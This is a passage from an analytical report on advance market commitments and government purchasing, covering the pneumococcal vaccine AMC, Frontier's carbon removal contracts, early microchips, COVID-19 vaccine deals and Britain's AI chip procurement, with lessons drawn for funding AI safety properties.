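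They then estimated how many infants would have missed pneumococcal vaccine if its ratio had followed rotavirus vaccine's slower path. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of the world's infants received pneumococcal vaccine in one year, and that the ratio was 0.9 for that vaccine and 0.4 for rotavirus vaccine. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries would be 36 percent, compared with 16 percent at the rotavirus ratio. If those countries had 80 million infants, the lower coverage would mean 16 million fewer vaccinated that year. Kremer and colleagues added up the actual differences for years two to ten and got 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, those extra vaccinations added more than 12 million years of healthy life.

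They chose rotavirus because the other candidates were poorer matches. Three of the six vaccine programmes running at the time used old vaccines. Few rich countries give yellow fever vaccine, and the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine goes to older children, who are harder to reach.

Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not provide a valid counterfactual. Nobody knows whether or when companies would have developed the vaccines without the AMC, how much push funding sponsors would have spent, or what prices they would have paid. The method also counts the effects of several other differences between the two vaccines as effects of the AMC. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, which the Boston Consulting Group carried out in 2015, found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage was three to four times that of rotavirus vaccine and another childhood vaccine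 at the same stage. But the consultants also credited a separate programme that promoted pneumococcal vaccines and a strong WHO recommendation that came before the AMC, and they concluded that the results could not be attributed to the AMC alone.

Gavi's final evaluators reached a similar view after interviewing 71 experts and comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with three others. They thought the AMC had probably raised coverage, though countries' demand might have been strong enough without it. Gavi (2020) told its board that poorer countries began using the vaccine one year after rich ones, compared with a typical delay of ten years. Some of that improvement may reflect timing, since the new vaccines were almost ready when the AMC opened.

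Kremer and colleagues argue that even a small chance of speeding up the vaccine would have justified the AMC, because the vaccine does so much good for its price. Chen and colleagues' estimates weaken this argument, because they imply that each dose does less good than Kremer and colleagues assumed.

### The Unjournal reviews

Three researchers evaluated the paper by Kremer and colleagues for the Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, and all were positive overall. Joel Tan checked whether the result depended on the choice of rotavirus as the comparison. The spreadsheet for this check, *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment*, compares average coverage over 12 years in the 54 countries that Gavi now supports. Pneumococcal vaccine averaged 49 percent, against 12 percent for rotavirus, 9 percent for yellow fever and 2 percent for HPV. The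 AMC's estimated effect is 38 percentage points when compared with a weighted average of the three alternatives, and 37 when compared with rotavirus alone. The choice of rotavirus therefore mattered little, but all these comparisons depend on the assumption that pneumococcal vaccine would have spread as slowly as the others without the AMC.

Tan suspected that the estimate of 12 million healthy years was somewhat too high, because it relied on an old study and the harm from pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the AMC. Dan Tortorice wanted further estimates based on different assumptions about what would have happened without the AMC. Kremer, Snyder and Levin (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Advance Market Commitments"*, largely agreed and accepted that readers should treat the estimate with caution. They added that it takes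 the vaccine's arrival date as given, so it understates the benefit if the AMC also sped up its arrival. Gavi's final evaluators found no evidence that it did, so this correction is probably small.

The third reviewer was David Manheim, co-author of the proposal to insure vaccine makers against failure. He thought the world badly needed more AMCs for known diseases but expected them to be less useful for new diseases and distant targets. Kremer and colleagues agreed that other tools can suit those cases better. They had focused on AMCs because they knew of one that donors had tried at scale, but of no recent research prize of similar size.

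### Was the vaccine coming anyway?

MSF's first objection is that the donors chose a disease that already had a vaccine. Poor countries lacked it because of its price, and the companies working on better versions had started before the AMC existed. The record supports this. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were nearly finished when the programme opened, and they qualified in 2010. Only one more vaccine, the Serum Institute's, qualified before the programme closed, and Gavi's evaluators found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated its development. They did credit the AMC with encouraging multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped companies expand supply.

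Kremer and colleagues reply that the vaccine was a close target, where production capacity matters more than research. That is a fair defence of the design, but accelerating vaccine development was the first of the programme's four official objectives. They also explain that donors tend to choose close targets because companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby for a commitment, and because politicians gain little from a success that arrives after they leave office. They suggest launching several AMCs together, some for close targets and some for distant ones.

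Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also found that the commitment had little effect on research but sped up the rollout. They suggest that the fund may have been too small to stimulate research, though a simpler explanation is that the leading vaccines were already in late-stage development. Either way, the pilot offers little evidence about how commitments work for products that are still far from being developed, and many AI safety properties are similarly distant.

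### Was the price too high?

Complaints about overpaying began before the pilot. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light 2005) criticised the original proposal as poor advice to governments and foundations because it would spend billions to match what large companies earn from major Western drugs. MSF later argued that the pilot's designers lacked the production cost data and industry expertise to negotiate well. With better data, they might have set a cap below $3.50 that companies would still have accepted.

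Kremer and colleagues answer that the right test is the lowest price at which a company will take part, not production cost. That price can be well above what a dose costs to make, because the subsidy may not cover the whole factory and a low price may prompt richer countries to demand the same. They also point out that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose outside the AMC.

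They then calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. Suppose the donors could otherwise buy a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries in 2009. A dose that saves 0.063 healthy years is then worth about $103 to them. At a tail price of $2, the dose costs them $3.55 after accounting for the average subsidy, delivery and the country's co-payment, so they gain almost $100. Offering $2 instead of $3.50 saves them only $1.50 per dose, so it is the worse choice if the risk of refusal is above 1.5 percent.

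The 1.5 percent comes from the appendix, while the main text gives 4 percent for what it describes as the same benchmark. The difference matters less than the assumption about what else the donors could do with the money. If they could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $150, they should accept a risk of up to 25 percent. The 1.5 percent would also rise, to about 22 percent, if each dose saved only a tenth as many healthy years.

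Later events suggest that the donors had some room to bargain. Both companies stayed as prices fell, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. Their calculation also assumes that a refusal would have left countries with no vaccine. But one of the two suppliers might have refused while the other stayed, causing a shortage instead.

The same logic suggests that the co-payment was too high. Even if the money could have bought a healthy year of life elsewhere for $150, making the vaccine free to countries would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of children immunised by 5 percent. India alone could have added about 53 percent, so a 9 percent chance of bringing India in from the start would have justified dropping the co-payment.

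### Did the money go to the wrong companies?

Pfizer and GSK received contracts worth $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund. MSF's *US$262 million subsidy should not go to pharma giants Pfizer and GSK* (2019) called on Gavi's board to stop paying them from what remained. A Gavi spokesperson told the medical news site Healio (2019) that the market for the vaccine was one of Gavi's healthiest, particularly in supply. MSF objected mainly to the lack of competition. It argued that the AMC had done nothing meaningful to encourage manufacturers in developing countries and included no plan for sharing technology with them. The Serum Institute's executive director said he had predicted years earlier that the large companies would take most of the money, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us".

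The donors wanted several suppliers, and Kremer and colleagues think that holding money back may have helped bring in the Serum Institute. But the institute also received substantial push funding for its vaccine, so its entry is weak evidence for the AMC. Gavi's evaluators found that the programme did relatively little to create price competition, because a new supplier entered much later than the programme's designers had expected.

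Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that if UNICEF had offered the whole fund sooner instead of holding money back, more children might have received the vaccine in the early years. Only GSK and Pfizer could have supplied the vaccine at that time, so an even larger share of the money would have gone to them. A government funding today's few frontier AI developers would face the same choice between getting results sooner and keeping money for later entrants.

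## Advance purchases of carbon removal

Carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air and storing it, has almost no natural customers, whereas parents want vaccines for their children even when they can't pay for them. Removing a tonne of CO2 costs hundreds of dollars, and everyone in the world shares the benefit, so the buyer gets almost none of it. Many AI safety properties have a similar problem. A developer gains something from better protection against model theft, but most of the people a stolen model might harm are not the developer's customers. Unlike carbon removal, which companies sell on its own, a safety property is usually part of a model that people want for other reasons.

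### What Frontier offered

In April 2022 the payments company Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey's sustainability practice launched Frontier, a Stripe subsidiary that arranges purchases of carbon removal for its members. They planned to spend $925 million by 2030. Frontier's launch announcement, *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*, estimated that carbon removal technologies had removed fewer than 10,000 tonnes by 2021. Climate models indicated that about 6 billion tonnes a year would be needed by 2050.

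Four more companies added $100 million in 2023. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), buyers including Google and the AI developer Anthropic then brought the total to $1.8 billion, for contracts that can run until 2040. The three announced sums add up to $1.94 billion, so some of the earlier money may no longer be committed. The 2026 announcement does not mention Meta.

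Frontier looks for methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years and do not compete for farmland. They must also have a path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. These criteria mostly describe what a technology might become, so someone has to judge each applicant. Under the 2005 vaccine proposal, any company that met the standard would have had a right to the guaranteed price. A carbon removal company, by contrast, can only apply to Frontier, whose staff negotiate the price and decide whether to recommend a purchase.

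Frontier calls the scheme an AMC, but it works through two kinds of contract with named suppliers. Start-ups testing a new method can get a prepurchase, for which Frontier lists amounts of about $250,000 to $1.5 million. This is push funding, since the buyers pay before the supplier has removed any carbon and, as Frontier's *AB 1305 Disclosure* acknowledges, have no recourse if it fails. More mature suppliers can sign an offtake agreement, which is effectively an advance purchase agreement. These are usually worth $10 million to $50 million, and the buyers pay only for tonnes delivered.

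### One contract from price to payment

In May 2024 Frontier's buyers agreed to pay Vaulted Deep, a Houston company, $58.3 million to remove 152,480 tonnes of CO2. Vaulted turns sewage sludge, manure and food waste into a slurry and pumps it into deep wells. If the waste rotted or burned on the surface, it would release CO2 that plants had absorbed. The agreement schedules deliveries from 2024 to 2027, with 18,321 tonnes due in the first year, and gives buyers the option to buy more from later projects at lower prices (Frontier 2024). The average price is $382 a tonne, which Frontier's *Vaulted* says includes the cost of measurement and verification.

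Vaulted calculates how much CO2 it has removed by weighing the carbon in the waste, converting that to CO2, and subtracting the emissions from transport and energy. For example, a batch of waste containing 300 tonnes of carbon corresponds to 1,100 tonnes of CO2, because CO2 weighs 44/12 as much as the carbon in it. If the trucks and pumps emitted 100 tonnes, Vaulted has 1,000 tonnes to sell, worth $382,000 at the average price. An outside verifier checks the calculation before a registry, which issues and tracks carbon credits, assigns the tonnes to the buyer.

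Frontier published its standard contract three months after the Vaulted deal. In the current version, *Offtake agreement template* (2025), the supplier sends an invoice within 30 days of each delivery, and the buyer pays the agreed price for each tonne received. If a project produces less than planned, the buyer receives its share of the smaller amount. For example, a buyer due 40,000 of a planned 100,000 tonnes would receive and pay for 24,000 if the project produced only 60,000.

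The supplier owes no damages for a shortfall, but the buyer can end the contract if deliveries fall below a set minimum. The buyer has few other grounds for ending it. Latitude Media's *What to know about Frontier's carbon removal offtake template* (2024) explains that this limit was meant to reassure lenders, who might otherwise refuse to finance a project. It also protects suppliers against hold-up, in which a buyer demands better terms after the supplier has invested. However, the template lowers the price if the supplier sells to another buyer for less, unless that buyer's order is much larger.

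In October 2024 Vaulted Deep (2024) announced its first delivery under the offtake agreement. Frontier reported that the company delivered 12,000 tonnes that year, more than any other removal company. Even if all of that went to Frontier's buyers, they received only about two-thirds of what the contract had scheduled.

### Deliveries and failures

By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress*, buyers had contracted for 1.84 million tonnes for $679 million. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 percent. At the average contract price, those tonnes are worth about $34 million, so four and a half years after the launch, buyers have yet to pay most of the promised money.

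Much of the undelivered tonnage is not due yet, and deliveries are growing quickly. Suppliers made about two-thirds of all deliveries so far after November 2025. But some contracts are far behind schedule. Lithos, which spreads crushed rock on farmland, agreed in 2023 to remove 154,240 tonnes. Latitude Media reported that Lithos expected to deliver more than half of that in 2024 and 2025, which would have been at least 77,000 tonnes. By November 2025, all of Frontier's suppliers together had delivered only about 28,000 tonnes.

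In its annual letter, Frontier (2026) told buyers that many suppliers had delivered late or fallen short. It blamed slow verification by registries, equipment that broke down as suppliers expanded, and long waits for CO2 storage. Frontier also reported that in 2025 suppliers started building plants that could eventually remove another 1.4 million tonnes a year, more than twice the capacity they began building in 2024. These plants may be the best evidence that the contracts are working, though they could still fail.

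Frontier expected some suppliers to fail outright. The best-known carbon removal company to close so far is Running Tide, an ocean removal company that shut down in 2024. It does not appear in Frontier's published list of deals, but American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) raised the concern that the closure had discouraged investors from backing other ocean projects.

### Prices against the $100 goal

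Frontier's contracts average about $370 a tonne. Frontier planned from the start to pay high early prices, so a high average alone does not mean the scheme has failed. A better test is whether later suppliers charge less than earlier ones. The table gives average prices for some of the agreements in *Writing*, Frontier's list of announcements.

| Method | Supplier | Signed | Tonnes | Average price per tonne |
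|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or other organic waste, stored underground | Charm Industrial | May 2023 | 112,000 | $473 |
| | Vaulted Deep | May 2024 | 152,480 | $382 |
| | NULIFE | December 2025 | 122,000 | $362 |
| Crushed rock that absorbs CO2 on farmland | Lithos | December 2023 | 154,240 | $370 |
| | Terradot | December 2024 | 90,000 | $300 |
| Machines that capture CO2 from the air | CarbonCapture | November 2023 | 45,500 | $440 |
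| | Heirloom | November 2023 | 26,900 | $989 |
| | Phlair | February 2025 | 47,000 | $651 |

Prices fell modestly for carbon removal using stored waste and crushed rock, although the suppliers use different processes in different places. The price of direct air capture (capturing CO2 from the air) did not clearly fall. Some contracts also require price cuts, such as Charm's, whose price must drop by at least 37 percent between 2024 and 2030, according to Biofuels Digest's *Frontier facilitates $53M in offtake agreement for Charm Industrial's CO2 capture*.

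Prices in the wider market have mostly risen. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average price of direct air capture rose from $315 a tonne in 2024 to $593 in 2025, and the average price of removal with crushed rock rose from $303 to $407. These averages are unreliable because few sellers publish prices, but every newer method the paper covered cost more than $100 a tonne. Frontier now expects direct air capture to cost $200 to $300 a tonne even at very large scale, which would fail its original cost criterion.

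### Who checks that a tonne is real

A country would eventually notice if a vaccine didn't work, but a company that pays to have a tonne of carbon dioxide removed may never find out that it wasn't, and can still report it as removed. Buyer and seller can therefore both be content with a bad measurement, which makes the outside verifier more important than in most purchases.

When Frontier began, no independent registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal, so it had to sign contracts before there was an agreed way to measure the carbon removed. Under its template contract, the supplier attaches a draft measurement protocol at signing, and the buyer must approve the final version before deliveries can start. The protocol must estimate the uncertainty in each measurement and reduce the number of tonnes counted to allow for it. This lets buyers contract for removal that scientists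 can't yet measure well. It also gives buyers some power to change the standard after signing, a power the vaccine working group had tried to take away from sponsors.

Some methods are much easier to measure than others. Suppliers can weigh waste before injecting it into a well. Crushed rock reacts slowly across thousands of fields, and some of the carbon ends up in the ocean, so suppliers have to rely on soil samples and models. Johnstone and colleagues report large uncertainties for crushed rock and for adding alkaline minerals to seawater, and say there are few independent assessments of how any of the newer methods perform. Suppliers may weigh biomass accurately, but growing or collecting the plants may have damaged a forest, or the project might have gone ahead without the credits. Frontier conceded in August 2026 that badly designed biomass projects had raised legitimate concerns about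 overstated benefits and deforestation.

These doubts seem to have influenced what people buy. Alexander Rink of CDR.fyi, which tracks the market, says biomass methods made up 96 percent of purchases in 2025 partly because they can be measured relatively clearly. Rink's *Durable CDR Market Update* (2026) adds that doubts about measurement and regulation have held back crushed rock and ocean methods. Johnstone and colleagues' data fit this account. New contracts for crushed rock fell from 365,000 tonnes in 2024 to 198,000 in 2025, while contracts for all the newer methods nearly quadrupled. Yet Frontier thinks biomass could remove at most 5 billion tonnes a year, against more than 10 billion for ocean methods. Buyers moved towards methods they could measure, not necessarily those with the most potential, and buyers of AI safety properties could easily do the same.

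### Did the promise create the companies?

About a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022, by Frontier's count, and hundreds are today. By the end of 2024, Frontier's buyers had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases and the first offtake buyer for 9 of the 11 with offtake agreements. These counts don't show how much of the growth Frontier caused, though a first customer clearly matters to a start-up. Another buyer might have come along later, and in the same years governments offered subsidies and Microsoft bought about 20 times as many tonnes as Frontier.

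Vaulted's history shows more clearly what the money did. The company's technology already existed at Advantek, a waste management business, where the team spent a year preparing before Vaulted became a separate company in September 2023. Frontier prepurchased 1,666 tonnes that same week. Vaulted's chief executive, Julia Reichelstein, told Latitude Media that the deal helped the company raise $8 million, and that Frontier's vetting mattered more than the number of tonnes. The later offtake agreement paid enough for Vaulted to operate wells it had inherited, which cost more to run than the ones it planned to build, so it could deliver sooner. Vaulted has since agreed to sell Microsoft up to 4.9 million tonnes by 2038, 32 times as much as Frontier's buyers ordered.

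In this case the promise mainly helped a nearly finished technology reach the market faster, much as the pneumococcal AMC did. Frontier has also supported less developed methods, but mostly through prepurchases and research grants. Four of its first seven offtake agreements went to companies that already had prepurchases from Frontier or Stripe. Its record is therefore better evidence about combining push and pull funding than about the effect of a promise to buy on its own.

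### Microsoft's pause

Frontier accounts for about 4 percent of the market. CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report from Taiwan's national news agency, put total sales by June 2026 at 49 million tonnes, worth about $12 billion. Rink calculated that Microsoft had bought 78.5 percent of the tonnes buyers had disclosed by April. Microsoft signed contracts one at a time to meet its own climate targets, without making an open promise like Frontier's, and suppliers planned in the hope that it would sign more.

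In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had been calling developers to say that purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026) quoted the company's sustainability chief as replying that the programme "has not ended". A month later Microsoft agreed to buy another 650,000 tonnes. But CNA reported in June that Microsoft had told some start-ups it would suspend further purchases, and that the company said its existing contracts might be enough to meet its targets.

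The pause has not yet caused a collapse, partly because Microsoft still has to pay for tonnes it has already contracted to buy. Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) noted that suppliers have yet to deliver much of what Microsoft ordered. Smaller buyers also matter more than their share of orders suggests. Rink found that customers other than Microsoft and Frontier had ordered only 17 percent of the tonnes but received 90 percent of those delivered. Many of them bought biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste that is relatively cheap and already available. They could keep the biochar market going but are unlikely to pay for large new plants.

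### Waiting for governments

Some governments have begun to buy carbon removal or plan to. In November 2026, Canada approved 19 domestic projects as suppliers (Ranevska, 2026, *Canada Launches Landmark Carbon Removal Procurement, Listing 19 Approved Suppliers*). It used a standing offer, which sets the terms on which departments may buy but does not oblige them to order anything. Developers therefore could not count on it for revenue as they could on an offtake agreement. The United States has restored funding for direct air capture hubs, but that money helps build plants and does not guarantee sales.

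Other governments are working on rules that would make polluters buy carbon removal. The European Union is considering whether companies could use permanent removal to meet their obligations in its emissions market, and Britain is further along with a similar plan. Rink does not expect such policies to replace Microsoft's purchases within the next few years. Johnstone and colleagues think that voluntary demand is probably too small to expand the industry much, and that the industry will need buyers who are legally required to purchase removal.

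In 2024 Frontier estimated that the carbon removal industry would need about $20 billion a year by 2030, more than ten times the total that Frontier's members have pledged. It now wants each new deal to set out how a government mandate, regulation or purchase programme could cover the cost once the contract expires. The pneumococcal AMC had less need for such a plan because Gavi was there to keep buying vaccine after the subsidy ran out. Carbon removal has no equivalent buyer. An AI safety property that customers won't pay for would also need a long-term buyer, or a law requiring it.

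## Governments as guaranteed first customers: microchips, COVID-19 vaccines and British AI chips

Carbon removal companies are still waiting for governments to become large, dependable customers, but governments have already done this in other industries. American missile and space programmes bought most of the first microchips, the US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines before their trials had finished, and Britain has agreed to buy AI chips from companies that are still bringing them to market.

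### Missiles, spacecraft and the first microchips

A microchip, or integrated circuit, combines several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built the first working version in 1958, and a year later Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor designed one that was easier to manufacture. Their employers paid for this work. The armed forces were funding other ways to shrink electronics, including an Army programme with RCA and an Air Force programme with Westinghouse, but neither led to the microchip. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a development contract of about $1 million in 1959, after Kilby's invention. Fairchild relied even less on public research money, and Noyce estimated that the Defense Department never supplied more than 4 percent of its research budget.

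The government mattered much more as a customer. In 1962, engineers chose Texas Instruments chips for the Minuteman II missile's guidance computer and Fairchild chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. Early chips cost far more than the separate components they replaced, so few commercial customers wanted them, but missile and spacecraft designers would pay extra to save weight and space. The table uses figures from economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, with the number of chips calculated by dividing the value of production by the average price.

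| Year | Average price per chip | Chips made in the US | Share bought for defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 80,000 | 100 percent |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 2.2 million | 85 percent |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 29 million | 53 percent |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 134 million | 37 percent |

The price of chips fell by 90 percent in four years, while defence and space programmes were still buying more than half of them. The Minuteman missile programme alone bought about a fifth of the chips sold in 1965. As companies made more chips, they learned to waste fewer, and the cost of each one dropped. Government orders were only part of the reason prices fell. In the mid-1960s Fairchild also priced some chips below cost to win commercial customers, expecting its costs to soon fall to match.

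Both programmes needed chips that almost never failed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed the Apollo computer, built nearly all of its logic from a single type of chip, so suppliers made the same part in very large numbers and could trace the causes of failure. MIT's engineers tested each batch and rejected the batches that did badly. Commercial buyers in 1960 had no comparable evidence that microchips would last.

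*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) cites the economist David Mowery's argument that the contract to supply chips for missile guidance was the "prize" that led Texas Instruments to develop the microchip. Jack Kilby built the company's first microchip about four years before that contract, so the company was not responding to a promise to buy. At most, it expected the military to buy smaller circuits if someone could make them. The military's orders are better evidence that a large customer can turn an existing invention into a cheap and reliable product.

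Lasers followed a similar path, though with more public research money at the start. Three military agencies funded competing teams, and Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, demonstrated the first laser in 1960. The Defense Department still accounted for 63 percent of the laser market in 1969, according to *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022). Its purchases gave company laboratories a reason to keep improving lasers until businesses wanted them for communications, cutting and welding. Supermarket scanners and optical discs followed in the 1980s.

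### Does the prospect of a contract raise private research?

Microchips and lasers are famous examples of government buying because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to its usual effects. *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) examines $4.2 trillion in US government contracts with listed companies. It focuses on a common but unwritten arrangement in which an agency pays a company to research a new technology. If the research goes well, the company can expect to receive the production contract without competing for it. Belenzon and Cioaca call this expectation guaranteed demand.

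NASA's Moon lander programme shows how strong the incentive can be. In April 2021 NASA gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion research contract and, because of budget pressure, dropped its plan to fund a second company. Three months later Blue Origin offered to spend up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond to the offer, but in 2023 it awarded Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

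*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) follows 4,520 companies from 1980 to 2015 and relates each company's research contracts to its own research spending three years later. It compares different years of the same company, adjusting for sales and past research.

A simple comparison could still mislead, because a company with a promising technology might both win more contracts and spend more of its own money. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore used changes in funding that had little to do with any one company. For example, Congress often gives an agency more or less money than it requested. When NASA gets an unexpected increase, companies in the industries it usually funds tend to win more contracts, whether or not their technology has improved. The study also used changes in research contracts across a company's wider industry and the shift in government priorities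 at the end of the Cold War.

An extra $10 million in research contracts raised a company's own research spending by $5.3 million. The company's scientists published 3 percent more papers, and the number of renowned scientists it employed rose by 12 percent. The number of patents did not change. Belenzon and Cioaca take papers as a sign of basic research and patents as a sign of later development, so the contracts seem to have encouraged basic research.

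Earlier estimates were similar. In the 2023 revision of their working paper, Belenzon and Cioaca put the increase at $4.7 million. They also cite a 1988 study of 169 contractors by the economist Frank Lichtenberg, who found that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts raised private research spending by 54 cents. Lichtenberg counted production contracts as well as research contracts, so the match may be partly luck.

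The $5.3 million may also overstate how much companies spent at their own expense. The accounts exclude research that a government contract pays for directly, but companies can often add some of their other research costs to the overheads they charge on later government contracts. They still take a risk by spending the money first.

The evidence that guaranteed demand caused the increase is indirect, because the promises were unwritten and no database records them. Cioaca found that 81 percent of companies that won a research contract later received a production contract without competition, compared with 35 percent of companies that never won a research contract. This fits that explanation, but agencies may have bought from the research winners anyway. Stronger evidence is that the effect appeared in large companies, which can usually manufacture what they invent. The effect also weakened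 over time as the government separated research from production. The share of product contracts awarded without competition fell from 78 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 2015. But large American companies were also withdrawing from basic science in those years for other reasons, so the effect could have weakened for several reasons.

These findings give only partial support for an AMC. They concern research contracts, which are push funding, combined with an informal expectation of later sales, so they don't show what a promise to buy would achieve by itself. The reward also worked because it shut out competitors, which an AMC does not do. In Belenzon and Cioaca's theoretical model, this closed arrangement is the better choice when the buyer can't easily observe research effort and the researcher can also produce the result. Frontier AI developers fit that description quite well, since they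 do their own research and sell the finished models. A government that used the same method on them would strengthen companies that already lead.

### Two ways to buy a COVID-19 vaccine

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, signed contracts to buy vaccines that were still in development. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Unlike Pfizer, Moderna also received about $955 million from the government towards its research and trials. In August the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Moderna for up to $1.525 billion, including a bonus for fast delivery.

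| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| US money for research and trials | None | $955 million |
| Purchase of the first 100 million doses | $1.95 billion | Up to $1.525 billion |
| Purchase price per dose | $19.50 | $15.25 |
| Purchase price and research money per dose | $19.50 | $24.80 |
| Who would have lost most from a failed trial | Pfizer and BioNTech | The US government |

The Pfizer and Moderna deals were both advance purchase agreements, but only Pfizer's was pure pull funding. The government paid Pfizer $4.25 more per dose than it paid Moderna, or $425 million more in total, but would have owed Pfizer nothing if its vaccine had failed. If Moderna's vaccine had failed late in its trial, the government would already have spent most of the research money. It was also paying Moderna to manufacture doses during the trial, so it bore some of the risk that they would be unusable.

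The companies needed different things from the government. Pfizer could afford a trial of tens of thousands of people and had long experience of making vaccines. Its large trial began five days after it signed the contract, so the contract can't have prompted the work. It mainly gave Pfizer a reason to build up production early and gave the United States early access to doses. Other governments were just as eager to buy, so it is hard to judge how much difference the American order made. Germany also supported Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, with a grant of up to €375 million that September.

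Before its COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna had never brought a product to market. Government scientists helped design the vaccine, and public research money paid for much of the trial that showed it worked. The purchase contract then paid for production. Without the earlier support, a promise to buy doses would have been worth less to Moderna, because it would first have had to persuade investors to fund the trial and the factories.

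Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, a week apart. Because both succeeded, the outcomes don't show which contract worked better, especially as each suited the company that signed it. The government also made agreements for several other vaccines, some of which arrived much later, so it did not depend on choosing the right company or type of contract.

### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

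The British government had these vaccine purchases in mind when it announced its own AMC in November 2025. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes the plan as a "first customer" promise for chips that met set performance standards. The chips were for inference, which means running a trained AI model. The government initially set aside £100 million. Lumai welcomed the announcement in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) as a sign that Britain wanted to lead in the technology. The Oxford company, which uses light instead of electrons to do AI calculations, later won one of the contracts.

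In June 2026 the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and added a separate £250 million procurement for other specialised chips. Both are part of a £750 million project to build a supercomputer for British researchers, small companies and public bodies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026) assigned the remaining £350 million to hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure. The AMC chips should start work in early 2028, and the other specialised chips by the 2029–30 financial year.

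The official case for buying early is that AI hardware companies struggle to get beyond a prototype. A few large suppliers dominate the market, and customers are reluctant to trust a new chip that nobody has used on real work. If researchers run their models on it every day, other buyers can see how well it performs. New chip companies face a narrower problem than malaria vaccine makers, because companies around the world already want faster and cheaper inference and the only thing missing is a customer willing to go first.

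According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, suppliers' hardware must meet technical specifications agreed in advance and outperform the state of the art. The announcement gave no figures for speed, energy use or cost, but a buyer can measure all three, which makes chips much easier to specify than most AI safety properties. Britain is also spending at least £20 million to expand a laboratory where companies can test new hardware on realistic tasks.

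But the state of the art will have advanced by 2028. If the standard stays fixed after the companies sign, the government may receive chips that are already out of date. If it rises each year, a company could meet the original target and still lose the sale, the risk that the designers of the vaccine AMC wanted to avoid. As a compromise, the contract could set out a rising schedule of targets, so that both sides would know in advance what a chip delivered in 2028 had to do.

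The government had planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026 but announced them only in December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) names three winners, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, with contracts worth £146.8 million in total. The department expects them to create 450 jobs.

The award used almost all of the £150 million, so little is left for a fourth company, even one with a better chip. In this respect, the scheme is more like a set of competitively awarded advance purchase agreements than the open offer proposed for a malaria vaccine. The companies' risk will depend on whether the government pays on delivery or earlier, and on what it can do if a chip arrives late or performs badly.

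Even if a chip company delivers on time, the government could keep it waiting months to prove that its product works. New hardware needs a building, cooling and up to 10 megawatts of power, and in July 2026 the department was still looking for an organisation to host the machine. It asked candidates how they would install and test chips that nobody had operated at this scale.

### Must the winners be British?

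Stan (2026) reported in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* that the purchases were meant to stop chip companies leaving for the United States. But Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out that the Hardware Plan did not require the government to buy from companies based in Britain, so some of the money could help foreign industries. Several prominent British chip companies also have foreign owners. The government said only that British firms were "well placed to compete".

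All three winners were British, so the objection has not held for the AMC. It could still apply to the £250 million procurement, and a foreign company could buy one of the winners. Allowing only British firms to bid would have reduced these risks, but it would also have excluded better chips from elsewhere. The government wants both good computers for researchers and a domestic chip industry, and an open competition serves the first aim more reliably than the second.

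The government is an investor in both of the companies it chose as suppliers, so it will lose money on its shares if it rejects their chips. Its venture fund, Sovereign AI, invested in OLIX in August 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that the fund then invested in Fractile in November, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. The government chose both companies as suppliers a few weeks later. They may well have been the best candidates, but the vaccine AMC had an independent committee to decide whether a product qualified, and the case for one is stronger when the buyer owns part of the seller.

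### Paying British companies to develop AI

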